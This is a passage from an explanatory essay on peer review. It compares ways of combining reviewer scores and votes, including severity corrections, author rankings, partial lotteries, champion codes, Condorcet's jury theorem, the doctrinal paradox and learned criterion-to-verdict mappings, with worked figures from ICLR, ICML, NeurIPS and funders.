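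The mean score affects a paper's chance of acceptance far more than the spread of its scores does. For a paper with a 50% chance, raising the mean by half a point increases the chance to 84%. Raising the standard deviation of the scores by one point lowers the chance only as much as lowering the mean by 0.04 points. On average, then, area chairs treated a paper with scores of 7, 7 and 3 much like one with the same mean and three similar scores. They may still have treated individual papers very differently, depending on the content of the low review.

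Huang used final scores, which partly reflect the decision, because reviewers may raise a score once a paper seems likely to be accepted. First-round scores avoid most of this problem. Among papers that were not withdrawn, Arbuzov and colleagues found that the first-round mean predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.915 in 2023 and 0.870 in 2025. If ICLR had accepted the same number of papers by first-round mean, about three quarters of its 2025 list would have stayed the same. So replies, discussion and the area chairs' judgment decide about a quarter of the list.

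### Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers

The oldest complaint about averaging is that a severe reviewer can sink a paper. The standard repair assumes that

score = paper quality + reviewer offset + noise,

where the offset is how far the reviewer tends to score above or below other people. To estimate it, start with each paper's mean. Work out how far each reviewer's scores lie, on average, from the means of the papers they reviewed, and subtract that from their scores. Then recompute the papers' means and repeat until the numbers settle. In the earlier example, the third reviewer gave the paper with the suspect proof a 3. If that reviewer usually scores a point below everyone else, the 3 becomes a 4, the mean rises from 5.67 to 6, and the paper gets in.

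Even a perfect correction for reviewers' severity has a limited benefit. At NeurIPS 2014, the variance in scores was 1.28 for reviewers' shared opinion of a paper, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for reviewers' individual opinions of a paper. With these variances, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 1.28 / (1.28 + (0.24 + 1.27)/3), or 0.72. Removing severity entirely raises it to 0.75, about as much as adding half a review per paper.

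In practice the correction is imprecise because each reviewer scores so few papers. Even if we knew the true quality of a reviewer's five papers, the reviewer's average deviation would still contain the average of five particular opinions, with a variance of 1.27/5, or 0.25. That is as large as the variance in severity, so subtracting the raw estimate would add as much error as it removes. A reviewer who happened to get five papers that didn't suit them would look harsh. It is more sensible to subtract only about half of the estimated offset, which removes about half of the severity variance at best. Data on the same reviewers from earlier years would help more.

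Reviewers can also differ in ways that an offset doesn't capture. One may use the whole scale while another gives everything a 5 or a 6. In *Your 2 Is My 1, Your 3 Is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) proved that scores can be informative beyond the order in which each reviewer puts their papers, even if we know nothing about how reviewers use the scale. Many people had concluded the opposite. In the proof's simplest setting, a coin flip decides which of two reviewers gets which of two papers, and we assume only that each reviewer would score the better paper higher than the worse one. Neither reviewer has compared the papers, so orderings give only a 50% chance of picking the better one. Always picking the paper with the higher score may do no better. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a lenient reviewer might give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while a harsh reviewer would give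 them 0.3 and 0.1. Whichever paper the lenient reviewer gets will then have the higher score.

But one can beat 50% by picking the higher-scored paper with probability (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the gap between the scores. If the lenient reviewer has the better paper, the gap is 0.8 and the rule is right 90% of the time. If the harsh reviewer has it, the worse paper scores 0.5 higher and the rule is right 25% of the time. The average is 57.5%. The rule always beats a coin flip, because gaps are larger on average when the higher score belongs to the better paper. No conference would decide papers this way, and the gain can be tiny. But the result shows that scores keep some information however badly reviewers are calibrated, and replacing them with rankings loses it.

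Ranking papers from best to worst removes differences in how harsh or lenient reviewers are and in how widely they spread their scores. But a paper's rank depends on which other papers the reviewer was assigned. A reviewer with five strong papers must still put one of them last. Chance in the assignment matters a lot when each reviewer has three to six papers, as at most conferences, and less when they have more.

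### Medians, trimmed means and confidence weights

The median also limits the influence of one severe reviewer, as does a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging. For the scores 7, 7 and 3, both give 7, so the conference accepts the paper. With an odd number of reviewers, using the median is equivalent to a majority vote, because the median meets the acceptance threshold exactly when most of the scores do.

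The median provides this protection by discarding some of the information in the scores. If errors follow a normal distribution, the median of three scores has about 35% more error variance than their mean, so the median of three reviews is about as accurate as the average of 2.2. Using the median makes sense if wild scores are common, but they don't seem to be. Arbuzov and colleagues found that 5.2% of papers at ICLR 2025 had a single review far below the rest, while ordinary independent noise would produce 5.1%.

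*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to compare such rules when nobody knows the papers' true quality. The method splits the reviews at random into two halves, applies each rule to both halves, and measures how much the two resulting rankings differ. It repeats this many times and chooses the rule with the smallest average difference. The paper tries the method on 119 proposals for telescope time, each with six to eight scores, using 1,000 random splits. In the table, 0 means the two halves gave the same ranking, and unrelated rankings would score about 0.5.

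| Rule for combining the scores | Average difference between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.371 |
| Highest score | 0.409 |
| Lowest score | 0.444 |

The mean performed best, by a small margin. The median and the trimmed mean tied because each half contained only three or four scores, so dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the rest gives the median.

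The same test on rankings gave a similar result. At ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, each applicant ranks ten other proposals. The Borda count, a simple method that amounts to averaging each proposal's places, combined these rankings about as well as a fitted statistical model and the best scoring scheme found by a computer search. Dropping each proposal's best and worst places before averaging, as others had suggested, made the results less consistent.

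In artificial data, where Berker and colleagues knew the true ranking, the most consistent rule was also the most accurate. But measuring consistency can't reveal errors that all reviewers share, and it penalizes rules that rely on rare discoveries. If one reviewer out of ten finds a broken proof, using the lowest score is the only rule in the table certain to reject the paper. That reviewer can be in only one half of the split, though, so the two halves disagree and the rule appears inconsistent.

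Weighting reviews by the reviewers' stated confidence has some basis, but it improves the average very little. At ICLR 2025, the noise between two confident reviewers was 3.9, against 5.1 between two less confident ones. For a paper with two reviewers of each kind, weighting each review in proportion to 1/noise raises the reliability of the mean from 0.470 to 0.474. In 2023, when the gap was wider, reliability would have risen from 0.54 to 0.55. Huang found that more confident reviewers gave slightly lower scores at ICLR from 2018 to 2022, so weighting by confidence would also make the decision a little harsher for papers that attract expert reviewers.

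### Asking authors to rank their own papers

All these repairs rearrange information that the reviewers have already given. The Isotonic Mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su proposed in 2021, adds some from the authors. An author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst. The conference then looks for adjusted scores that respect this order and are otherwise as close as possible to the reviewers' scores. If *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the reviewers' mean scores in the author's order, the adjusted scores *r*₁, *r*₂, … minimise

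(*y*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *r*₂)² + …, subject to *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ ≥ ….

Suppose an author's four papers have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks the third above the second. The scores of 7 and 4 contradict that ranking, so both become 5.5, their average, and the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. Scores that already agree with the ranking don't change. Su has proved that under certain conditions authors do best by ranking honestly.

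Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested this with 1,342 authors' rankings of 2,592 papers, after promising the authors that the rankings would not affect decisions. For each paper, they picked one review score at random, adjusted it using the rankings, and checked how well it predicted the mean of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the average squared error by 19% to 23%, from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

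Part of this gain does not depend on what authors know. A single score is so noisy that pulling two papers' scores together tends to reduce the squared error even when the ranking is random. If each author had two papers of unrelated quality and scores were as noisy as at ICLR in 2023, a random ranking would contradict the scores half the time, and the resulting averaging would cut the squared error by about 11%. But conferences use the mean of three or four scores, which leaves less noise to remove.

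Authors do know something about the relative quality of their own papers. Their top-ranked papers had a mean score of 4.80 before the authors replied to reviews, against 4.50 for their bottom-ranked ones, and the conference accepted 38% of the first group and 26% of the second. Even so, for 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as high as the highest-ranked one. Among the ranked papers, 83% of the top 30% by raw score were also in the top 30% by adjusted score, so using the mechanism for decisions would have changed about one accepted paper in six.

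The adjustment has several problems when used that way. A professor might rank a student's paper first to help the student find a job, and only 59% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. The adjustment also does nothing for authors with a single paper and more for those with many, which makes comparisons across authors uneven. Su and colleagues recommend using the adjusted scores only to direct attention.

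ICML adopted that suggestion for 2026. Its programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, announced in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that rankings would help flag papers that need more attention. ICML computes the adjusted scores before the authors reply to the reviews and alerts the area chair when the adjusted scores differ greatly from the reviewers' scores. The area chair can then recruit another reviewer or re-examine the existing reviews. A large difference in either direction triggers the alert, so it can flag a paper that the author thinks the reviewers overrated or underrated.

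### What nobody can repair afterwards

Scores leave out some information. ICLR 2027 replaced its six rating levels with four, and most papers had three reviews. Three whole numbers from 1 to 4 can produce only ten different means, so tens of thousands of papers share ten values. Arbuzov and colleagues found 7,667 papers with scores of 2, 2 and 3, 675 with 1, 3 and 3, and 215 with 1, 2 and 4. All of these have a mean of 2.33, which is the cutoff for any acceptance rate between about 17% and 38%.

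In their simulation, 17% of papers score above the acceptance cutoff and 21% tie at it. Replacing the mean with the best statistical estimate of each paper's quality raises the share of accepted papers that should have been accepted only from 58.5% to 58.7%. No calculation can recover the detail lost when reviewers who would have said 2.4 and 1.6 both wrote down a 2. If reviewers had given the same opinions on a continuous scale, the share would have been 61.7%.

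A score can also mean different things in different fields. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared papers with nearly the same mean score. Among papers that scored about 5.0, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

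That comparison exaggerates the problem. It picks the two extremes from 55 topics with about 80 papers each, and chance alone would separate them by nearly 20 percentage points. It also pools six years, during which the score needed for acceptance fell, so a topic that became popular in 2026 looks favoured. Within 2026 alone, acceptance rates for papers scoring about 5.0 typically differed by 6 percentage points between two topics. Knowing a paper's topic still helped predict the decision after Xu and colleagues accounted for score and year, but the statistical evidence is moderate (*p* = 0.018 or 0.028 in their stricter tests).

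A difference in acceptance rates between fields doesn't prove unfairness, because area chairs may know that reviewers in one field rarely give high scores and correct for it. But nobody records these corrections, so nobody can check them. A formula can't easily replace them, because the method for estimating reviewer offsets compares people who scored the same paper, and reviewers of theory and of medical imaging rarely do. If reviewers across a whole field score half a point low, the method provides little basis for distinguishing harsh scoring from weaker papers.

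### Many quick rankings instead of a few full reviews

Another option is to change what reviewers produce in the first place. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, propose a process in stages:

1. An AI system reads each paper and turns back the weakest fifth, judging only form and basic soundness.
2. An AI system drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, with its problem, idea, claimed result and evidence, and the authors correct it.
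3. Authors of other submissions rank the summaries in sets of ten. Twenty people rank each paper this way.
4. The top 30% of submissions get three full reviews each. Reviewers check whether the paper delivers what the summary promised, and the final ranking combines their scores with the earlier rankings.

The reliability formula shows why this could work. The proposal assumes a review noise of 2.45, or a correlation of 0.29 between two reviews. Three reviews then have a reliability of 0.55. If placing a summary is as informative as a full review, twenty placings have a reliability of 0.89. At six minutes each, they take two hours, which is the time the proposal allows for one full review. Even if each placing is three times as noisy, twenty would have a reliability of 0.73.

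In the simulations, the staged process takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of 6. It accepts 95.5% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today, and still accepts 86% of them if ranking a summary is three times as noisy as a full review. If the process were rerun, 73% of the accepted papers would be accepted again, compared with about half today. With ICLR 2027's higher noise, it finds 76% of the best quarter of papers, while three full reviews on ICLR's four-level scale find 53%. Xie and Lui had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler two-round scheme, which improved accuracy by up to 30% for the same work or less.

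These gains depend on the untested assumption that people who read a summary in six minutes judge roughly what a full reviewer judges. They can't see a broken proof, and a paper with an attractive claim could push out a sounder one before anyone reads either in full. They may also share a preference for ideas that are easy to explain. When Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that part of the noise is common to all readers, the share of 3–10% papers accepted fell to 81.5%, which is still above today's 74% but removes much of the gain. Authors who rank their competitors also have a reason to cheat, and papers that the process cuts early get no written review.

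ALMA's experience suggests that ranking by applicants is at least feasible at scale, since more than 1,600 people did it in each of the two rounds that Berker and colleagues analysed. But they ranked actual proposals, not summaries of finished research. A conference could test the idea with little extra effort by having authors rank summaries alongside its normal reviewing and comparing the results.

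### Drawing lots near the acceptance line

If the reviews don't show which submissions near the cutoff are better, a conference or funder can choose among them by lot. In a partial lottery, the organisers accept the clearly best submissions, reject the clearly worst and draw from those in between. In a simpler version, they draw from everything above a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have used the simpler version. The computer security conference USENIX Security used a lottery in 2025 to decide which accepted papers got long talks.

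Supporters argue that a lottery saves panels from long debates over tiny differences, gives risky research a better chance and stops reviewers' biases from deciding close cases. Drawing lots is also more honest than presenting a decision as based on merit when it depended on which three reviewers a paper happened to get.

One objection is that lotteries ignore information. If every reviewer scores one proposal above another and both clear the minimum standard, a draw from everything above the standard may fund the weaker and reject the stronger. Restricting the lottery to close cases makes this rarer, but someone must decide which cases are close. The Swiss National Science Foundation does so with a statistical model. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) estimate each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum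 of the probabilities that each other proposal is better, and a range of plausible values for that rank. Proposals of similar quality whose ranges include the funding line enter the lottery.

*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) points out that a lottery with fixed boundaries also moves the arbitrary cutoff to the edge of the lottery instead of removing it. Suppose a funder has two grants. It gives one to the best proposal and draws lots between the next two, which have a 50% chance each. If a reviewer raises the fourth proposal's score just enough for it to enter the lottery, its chance jumps from zero to a third, and the chances of the other two drop from a half to a third. The paper proposes letting the chance of selection rise gradually with the score, so that a small change in a score changes that chance only slightly.

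These arguments are about fairness and procedure and do not come from trials. To find out whether a lottery selects worse research, a funder would have to follow the winners and losers for years, and would still face the usual difficulty in measuring quality. The simulation of ICLR 2027 gives some idea of how much accuracy a draw would lose. To accept 32% of papers by mean score, the conference would take the 17% that scored above 2.33 and about 71% of those tied at 2.33. The mean cannot separate the tied papers, so a strict ranking by these scores is already a partial lottery. Drawing lots among the tied papers does almost as well as the best statistical estimate.

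## Voting on the verdict and voting on each criterion

A majority vote uses only each reviewer's yes or no, so the reviewers don't need a common scoring scale. The classic argument for it comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote. As stated in *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018), if the members judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows.

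If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five reviewers the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%. By the same theorem, if each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more reviewers lowers that figure further.

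If two independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time and a coin toss settles their disagreements, using both is no more accurate than using one. They are both right 49% of the time and split 42% of the time, and winning half the splits brings the total back to 70%. This matters a little more than it used to, because the US National Science Foundation lowered its minimum number of outside reviewers to two in late 2025, according to Monmouth University.

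Peer review fits the theorem's assumptions only loosely. Reviewers share some errors, which limits the gain from extra votes just as it limits the gain from averaging. The theorem also assumes there is a right answer, which is doubtful for a criterion like novelty. Reviewers are not equally reliable on every paper.

The correlation between reviewers gives a rough idea of whether 70% is realistic. If scores and quality follow a bell curve and half of the papers deserve acceptance, a reviewer judges a paper correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between two reviews. The first-round correlations at ICLR, from 0.19 to 0.27, give 64% to 67%, so 70% is slightly high. It is also an average over easy and hard cases. Reviewers do better than that on excellent and hopeless papers, and barely better than chance on papers near the acceptance threshold, where extra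 votes help least.

### What a vote loses and what it resists

Discarding the strength of reviewers' opinions loses information, and the correlation between reviews also helps to estimate how much. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.19, their votes will correlate at no more than (2/π) × arcsin(0.19), or 0.12, a maximum reached when each reviewer votes yes on half of the papers. At that correlation, the reliability formula for averages implies that the number of yes votes among five reviewers is about as informative as the mean score of three.

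A vote limits how much one reviewer can affect the decision. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 8 and the third thinks it is a 4. The mean is 6.67, so a conference with a cutoff of 6 accepts the paper. If the third reviewer writes 1 instead, the mean drops to 5.67 and the conference rejects it. In a vote, the reviewer would gain nothing by exaggerating.

### Unanimity, champions and golden tickets

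A conference can also require more or fewer accept votes than a majority. The table compares three rules for three independent reviewers, each of whom is right 70% of the time on both good and bad papers. The last column assumes that a quarter of submissions deserve acceptance.

| To accept a paper, the conference needs | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are good |
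|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes votes | 34% | 3% | 81% |
| At least two yes votes | 78% | 22% | 55% |
| At least one yes vote | 97% | 66% | 33% |

Requiring a unanimous yes keeps out nearly all the bad papers but also two thirds of the good ones. Requiring only one yes lets in almost every good paper, along with two thirds of the bad ones. Adding reviewers makes the unanimity rule stricter and the one-yes rule more lenient. With five reviewers, the unanimity rule would accept only 17% of good papers, while the one-yes rule would accept 83% of bad ones.

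The best-known attempt to give strong supporters more weight comes from software engineering. Nierstrasz (2000), in *Identify the Champion*, observed that programme committees in practice accept only the papers that some member argues for at the meeting, and proposed building the whole process around that fact. Reviewers state what they will do instead of how good the paper is:

- A: I will champion this paper.
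- B: The paper is fine, but I will not champion it.
- C: The paper is weak, but I will not fight it.
- D: The paper has serious problems, and I will argue for rejection.

The wording is meant to stop reviewers from writing "strong accept" about a paper that was merely the best in their pile. The chair then ignores the mean and sorts papers by their highest and lowest letters. A paper with AA or AB is almost certain to be accepted, and one with AC probably will be. The committee debates a paper with AD. For a BB, it has to find out whether anyone who likes the paper will defend it, and a BD is likely to be rejected.

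So under this scheme a paper almost always needs a champion, but having one is enough only if nobody argues against the paper. In the earlier example, a paper received two 7s, and a 3 for a broken proof. If neither favourable reviewer will champion it, the paper is a BD and probably fails. If one of them will, it is an AD, and the committee has to discuss the proof. The committee can see from the code, but not from the mean, that a reviewer objects.

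The evidence for the scheme is practical experience. Dick Kemmerer, who chaired the programme committee of the software engineering conference ICSE in 1998, told Nierstrasz that his committee accepted all the likely accepts with little discussion and rejected all the likely rejects with none, so it could spend its time on the mixed cases. Kemmerer had used six letters and would have preferred four, because the two middle ones caused trouble. The conference OOPSLA had very similar results that year. This is good evidence that the scheme saves time, but nobody compared the chosen papers with the ones another rule would have picked.

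The scheme also depends on reviewers using the letters as intended. In *Two-tier reviewing process*, a discussion on a mailing list for programming-language researchers, one contributor called the scheme far superior to what it had replaced but complained that reviewers tend to confuse expertise with confidence. The two differ because an expert may have skimmed the paper, while a careful outsider may be sure of a particular error. Nierstrasz asked for expertise separately but thought a confidence rating unnecessary, since unsure reviewers would give a B or C anyway.

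Some research funders let one reviewer overrule everyone else. In the Villum Experiment, a Danish grant scheme for unorthodox projects that made its first awards in 2017, reviewers work independently without knowing who the applicants are. Each may use a "golden ticket", or wildcard, to pick one application for funding regardless of the other scores, as CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* explains. Funders can also combine wildcards with a lottery, so that favoured proposals skip the draw, according to EUI Library's *Wildcard in the review panel*.

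Golden tickets are meant to help proposals that divide reviewers, which averaging puts at a disadvantage. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funders typically use a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Tickets also avoid the worst problem with the one-yes rule in the table, which is that a reviewer who can say yes to anything might approve a dozen mediocre proposals. A reviewer with only one ticket has to choose a favourite.

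Nobody knows whether the favourites turn out better than the proposals they displace. CFA, a research-policy centre at Aarhus University, received a grant to study the effects of the Villum scheme. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) examines a different question, how men and women fare in the scheme. This lack of evidence is typical, as Boudreau writes in a review of randomised experiments on peer review, revised in January 2026, that the field has seen only limited causal investigation.

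### When the votes contradict each other

So far each reviewer has cast one vote, on the verdict. Reviewers also judge each criterion separately, and a conference could count those judgments instead. Suppose a paper deserves acceptance if and only if it is both sound and novel, and that three reviewers judge it as follows.

| | Sound? | Novel? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
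| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three reviewers find the paper sound, two find it novel, and two want to reject it, so the majority is inconsistent even though each reviewer is consistent. With three criteria, a majority can endorse the paper on every criterion while all three reviewers vote to reject it. This happens when each reviewer finds the paper lacking on a different criterion.

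The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, called the doctrinal paradox, around 1990. It arises in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. Kornhauser and Sager admitted they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed", as Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) recall in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952.

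A cleverer way of counting won't solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no procedure can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments while meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of consistent reviews.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which reviewer gave which set of answers.
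- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The theorem applies whenever the questions include two separate claims, their combination ("both are true") and the denial of that combination. The group's judgments must be consistent and complete, meaning that the group accepts either each statement or its denial. The group must also accept whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

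The table above is enough to prove it for three reviewers. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, and the same number must produce the same result for every statement. Three statements have two supporters each: that the paper is sound, that it is novel, and that it is not both. If two supporters are enough, the conference accepts all three statements and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, it does not accept "not both", so by completeness it must accept "both", which implies that the paper is sound. But "sound" also has only two supporters, so the conference does not accept it, which is again a contradiction. The argument does not depend on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds rules and every other threshold.

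A vote on a single question doesn't have this problem. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, as List and Pettit recount in a companion paper. One condition, neutrality, requires the procedure to treat both options alike. A conference that considers wrong acceptances worse than wrong rejections has a good reason to drop neutrality, which it can do by accepting a paper only if the reviewers are unanimous.

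Each way around the theorem gives up something, and most are familiar from peer review. Reviewers can talk until their views converge enough that the troublesome combinations no longer arise. They don't need to agree completely; it is enough if they can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The middle reviewer is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgments match that reviewer's, which are consistent. A conference can also drop anonymity by giving an area chair the last word, drop systematicity by voting only on the criteria and deducing the verdict, or leave a question open.

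Conferences can also avoid the contradiction by treating soundness and novelty as necessary but not sufficient for acceptance. Grandi proves that majority voting on each question is always consistent if the rules connecting the questions can be broken down into conditions that each involve at most two questions. "No acceptance without soundness" and "no acceptance without novelty" each involve two, but "accept every paper that is sound and novel" links three. Without that last rule, the result in the table is consistent because a paper can be sound and novel but still not good enough, though this may be hard to explain to the author.

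### Which procedure is right more often

If the criteria are both necessary and sufficient, the conference must choose between counting votes on the criteria and counting votes on the verdict. Alabert and Farré compare how often each method gives the right answer. They assume that reviewers are independent, that each is equally likely to be right about either criterion, and that a reviewer's opinion on one criterion doesn't affect their opinion on the other.

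Suppose three reviewers each judge any given criterion correctly 70% of the time. If the paper is sound and novel, a majority recognises each strength with probability 0.784, so voting on each criterion leads to acceptance with probability 0.784², or 61%. In a vote on the verdict, a reviewer votes yes only after recognising both strengths, which happens 0.7² = 49% of the time. A majority of the three votes yes with probability 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³, also about 49%.

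If a paper fails one criterion, voting on each criterion wrongly accepts it with probability 0.784 × 0.216, or 17%. A single reviewer would wrongly accept it with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and a majority of three reviewers voting on the verdict would do so 11% of the time.

| The paper | Accepted by criterion votes | Accepted by verdict votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both criteria | 61% | 49% |
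| Fails one | 17% | 11% |
| Fails both | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the verdict is always stricter than voting on each criterion, so the better choice depends on which mistakes matter more. Alabert and Farré prove that if both error rates count equally, voting on each criterion is better for any odd number of reviewers from three up and any level of competence above one half. With three reviewers at 70% competence, it remains better unless a wrong acceptance counts for more than about 2.3 wrong rejections.

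That threshold comes from the paradox. With three reviewers, the two procedures disagree only about papers whose votes match the pattern in the three-reviewer table above. A good paper gets this pattern 13.0% of the time and a paper that fails one criterion gets it 5.6% of the time, a ratio of 7 to 3, so the pattern is some evidence in the paper's favour, but not strong evidence.

Error rates also leave out how many papers of each kind a conference receives. Suppose that half of all submissions are sound and half are novel, independently of each other, so that a quarter are both and deserve acceptance. If reviewers vote 2–1 that a paper is sound, there is a 70% chance that it is, and the same goes for novelty. A paper that passes both votes 2–1 therefore has a 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, chance of being both, so it is slightly more likely than not to deserve rejection even though each finding is probably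 true. At such a conference both procedures get about 19% of all decisions wrong and differ only in the kinds of error they make. If fewer than a quarter of submissions deserve acceptance, voting on the verdict produces fewer mistakes.

Criterion votes have a clearer advantage on larger panels. Alabert and Farré calculate that when eleven reviewers each judge each criterion correctly 70% of the time, criterion votes accept 85% of good papers, while verdict votes accept 47%. For papers that fail one criterion, the rates are 7% and 1.5%. Extra reviewers slightly reduce the chance that a good paper wins a verdict vote, because each reviewer sees both of its strengths less than half the time, and the jury theorem implies that adding such reviewers makes the majority less likely to be right. This happens whenever reviewers' competence on each criterion is below √0.5, or about 71%, as it probably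 is for real reviewers.

This favours voting on each criterion when reviewers can judge the criteria separately, the list is complete, and losing good papers is a serious problem. It would make even more sense if a theorist judged the proofs and someone else judged the novelty. Voting on the verdict is safer when a wrong acceptance does lasting harm, when most submissions fall just short, or when the criteria omit something important. The calculation also holds only if reviewers do judge each criterion separately, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper and marks it down on everything is in effect voting on the verdict several times.

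### Learning how criteria become a verdict

Review forms seldom include a yes-or-no question for each criterion, and real reviewers use more complex standards than "sound and novel." Reviewers also weigh the same criteria differently, which the philosopher Carole Lee calls commensuration bias.

In 2013, the artificial intelligence conference AAAI told reviewers how to turn eight criterion scores into a recommendation. The chairs wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so a "strong accept" required a 5 or 6 out of 6 on some criterion and no 1 on any. Under that rule, a clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect deserved a strong accept. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) report in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that many reviewers ignored the instructions.

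They propose to learn the mapping from the reviews instead. Let *x* be the criterion scores that reviewer *i* gives paper *a*, and *y* the same reviewer's overall score. The method looks for one function *f* that fits all reviewers as closely as possible. The only restriction is that a higher score on a criterion can never lower the result. The conference then replaces each overall score with *f*(*x*). To measure the fit, the method minimises

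(Σ*ᵢ* (Σ*ₐ* |*y* − *f*(*x*)|^*p*)^(*q*/*p*))^(1/*q*).

Here *p* controls how heavily a large miss on one paper counts, and *q* does the same for a reviewer whom the function fits badly overall. Nobody knows the correct mapping, so Noothigattu and colleagues choose *p* and *q* by asking which values give a fair way of combining opinions. They require three properties:

- **Consensus.** If all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, so does the function.
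- **Efficiency.** If one paper's overall scores, sorted from best to worst, are at least as high as another's at every position, its result is at least as high.
- **Strategyproofness.** No reviewer can pull the results closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

Only *p* = *q* = 1 satisfies all three. The common alternatives fail. With *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, a paper with scores of 2, 0 and 0 can get a lower result (0.25) than one with scores of 1, 0 and 0 (0.30). With *q* above 1, a paper that two reviewers score 1 and 0 gets 0.5, but the reviewer who gave it 1 can raise the result to exactly 1 by falsely reporting a 2.

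The proof assumes that everyone reviews every paper and agrees on its criterion scores. Under these assumptions, the winning method takes the median of the overall scores, which resists exaggeration for the same reason that a majority vote does. In practice, reviewers also disagree about the criterion scores. When the conference computes the verdict from those scores, a reviewer who wants a paper rejected can lower them instead of the overall score, and the theorem does not show that the method resists this.

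Noothigattu and colleagues tried the method on 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another large artificial intelligence conference. Reviewers had scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10. The learned function typically came within half a point of a reviewer's own overall score. Accepting the same number of papers by the new scores would have kept 79.2% of the accepted list and replaced about 135 papers. They consider the new list better because it reflects the whole community's priorities. But they compared it with the conference's final decisions, so some of the difference comes from cases where the committee had departed from the reviewers' scores.

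*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, May 2026) is larger and isolates the effect better. It fitted one mapping from criterion ratings to overall score across 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, where reviewers rate soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. Contribution accounts for 47% of the information the three ratings give about the overall score, and presentation accounts for the least. One more point on a criterion adds about 0.4 to the overall score (which runs from 0 to 10) when the other ratings are 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they are 3 or 4, so the mapping is not a weighted sum. ICLR's reviewers are thus closer to requiring both soundness and contribution than to letting one make up for the other, which is the kind of standard that produces the doctrinal paradox.

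Kitch and Shah then simulated a conference that accepts the top 29% of papers by mean score. Replacing reviewers' overall scores with those from the common mapping changed nearly 16% of the decisions. About half of these changes were from accept to reject, so more than a quarter of the accepted papers dropped out (0.16 / (2 × 0.29)).

Reviewers' priorities don't explain all of that. Two reviewers with identical priorities may both rate a paper's contribution as 3, one thinking "only just" and the other "almost a 4", and then give different overall scores. The form can't record that difference, so the common mapping erases it. Small shifts in score can also change the decision on papers near the acceptance line. In the same simulation, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's score by one level would flip the decision on about 30% of papers.

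A more basic objection is that some of the differences are legitimate. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that a reviewer may depart from the common mapping because of something the criteria don't cover. Theorists and experimentalists may have good reasons to value different things, and a single mapping learned from everyone would impose the larger group's standard on the smaller. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning separate mappings for different communities, though they leave open how to do so efficiently. Even then, the method would treat a reviewer's unusual but better judgment as an error to correct.

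This objection rules out replacing reviewers' scores automatically, but it is much weaker if a person looks at the unusual cases. About 1% of the ICLR reviews, or some 760, differed from the common mapping by more than 3 points. Programme chairs have in the past alerted area chairs to reviews like these, and an area chair can read such a review to see whether the reviewer had a reason for the difference.

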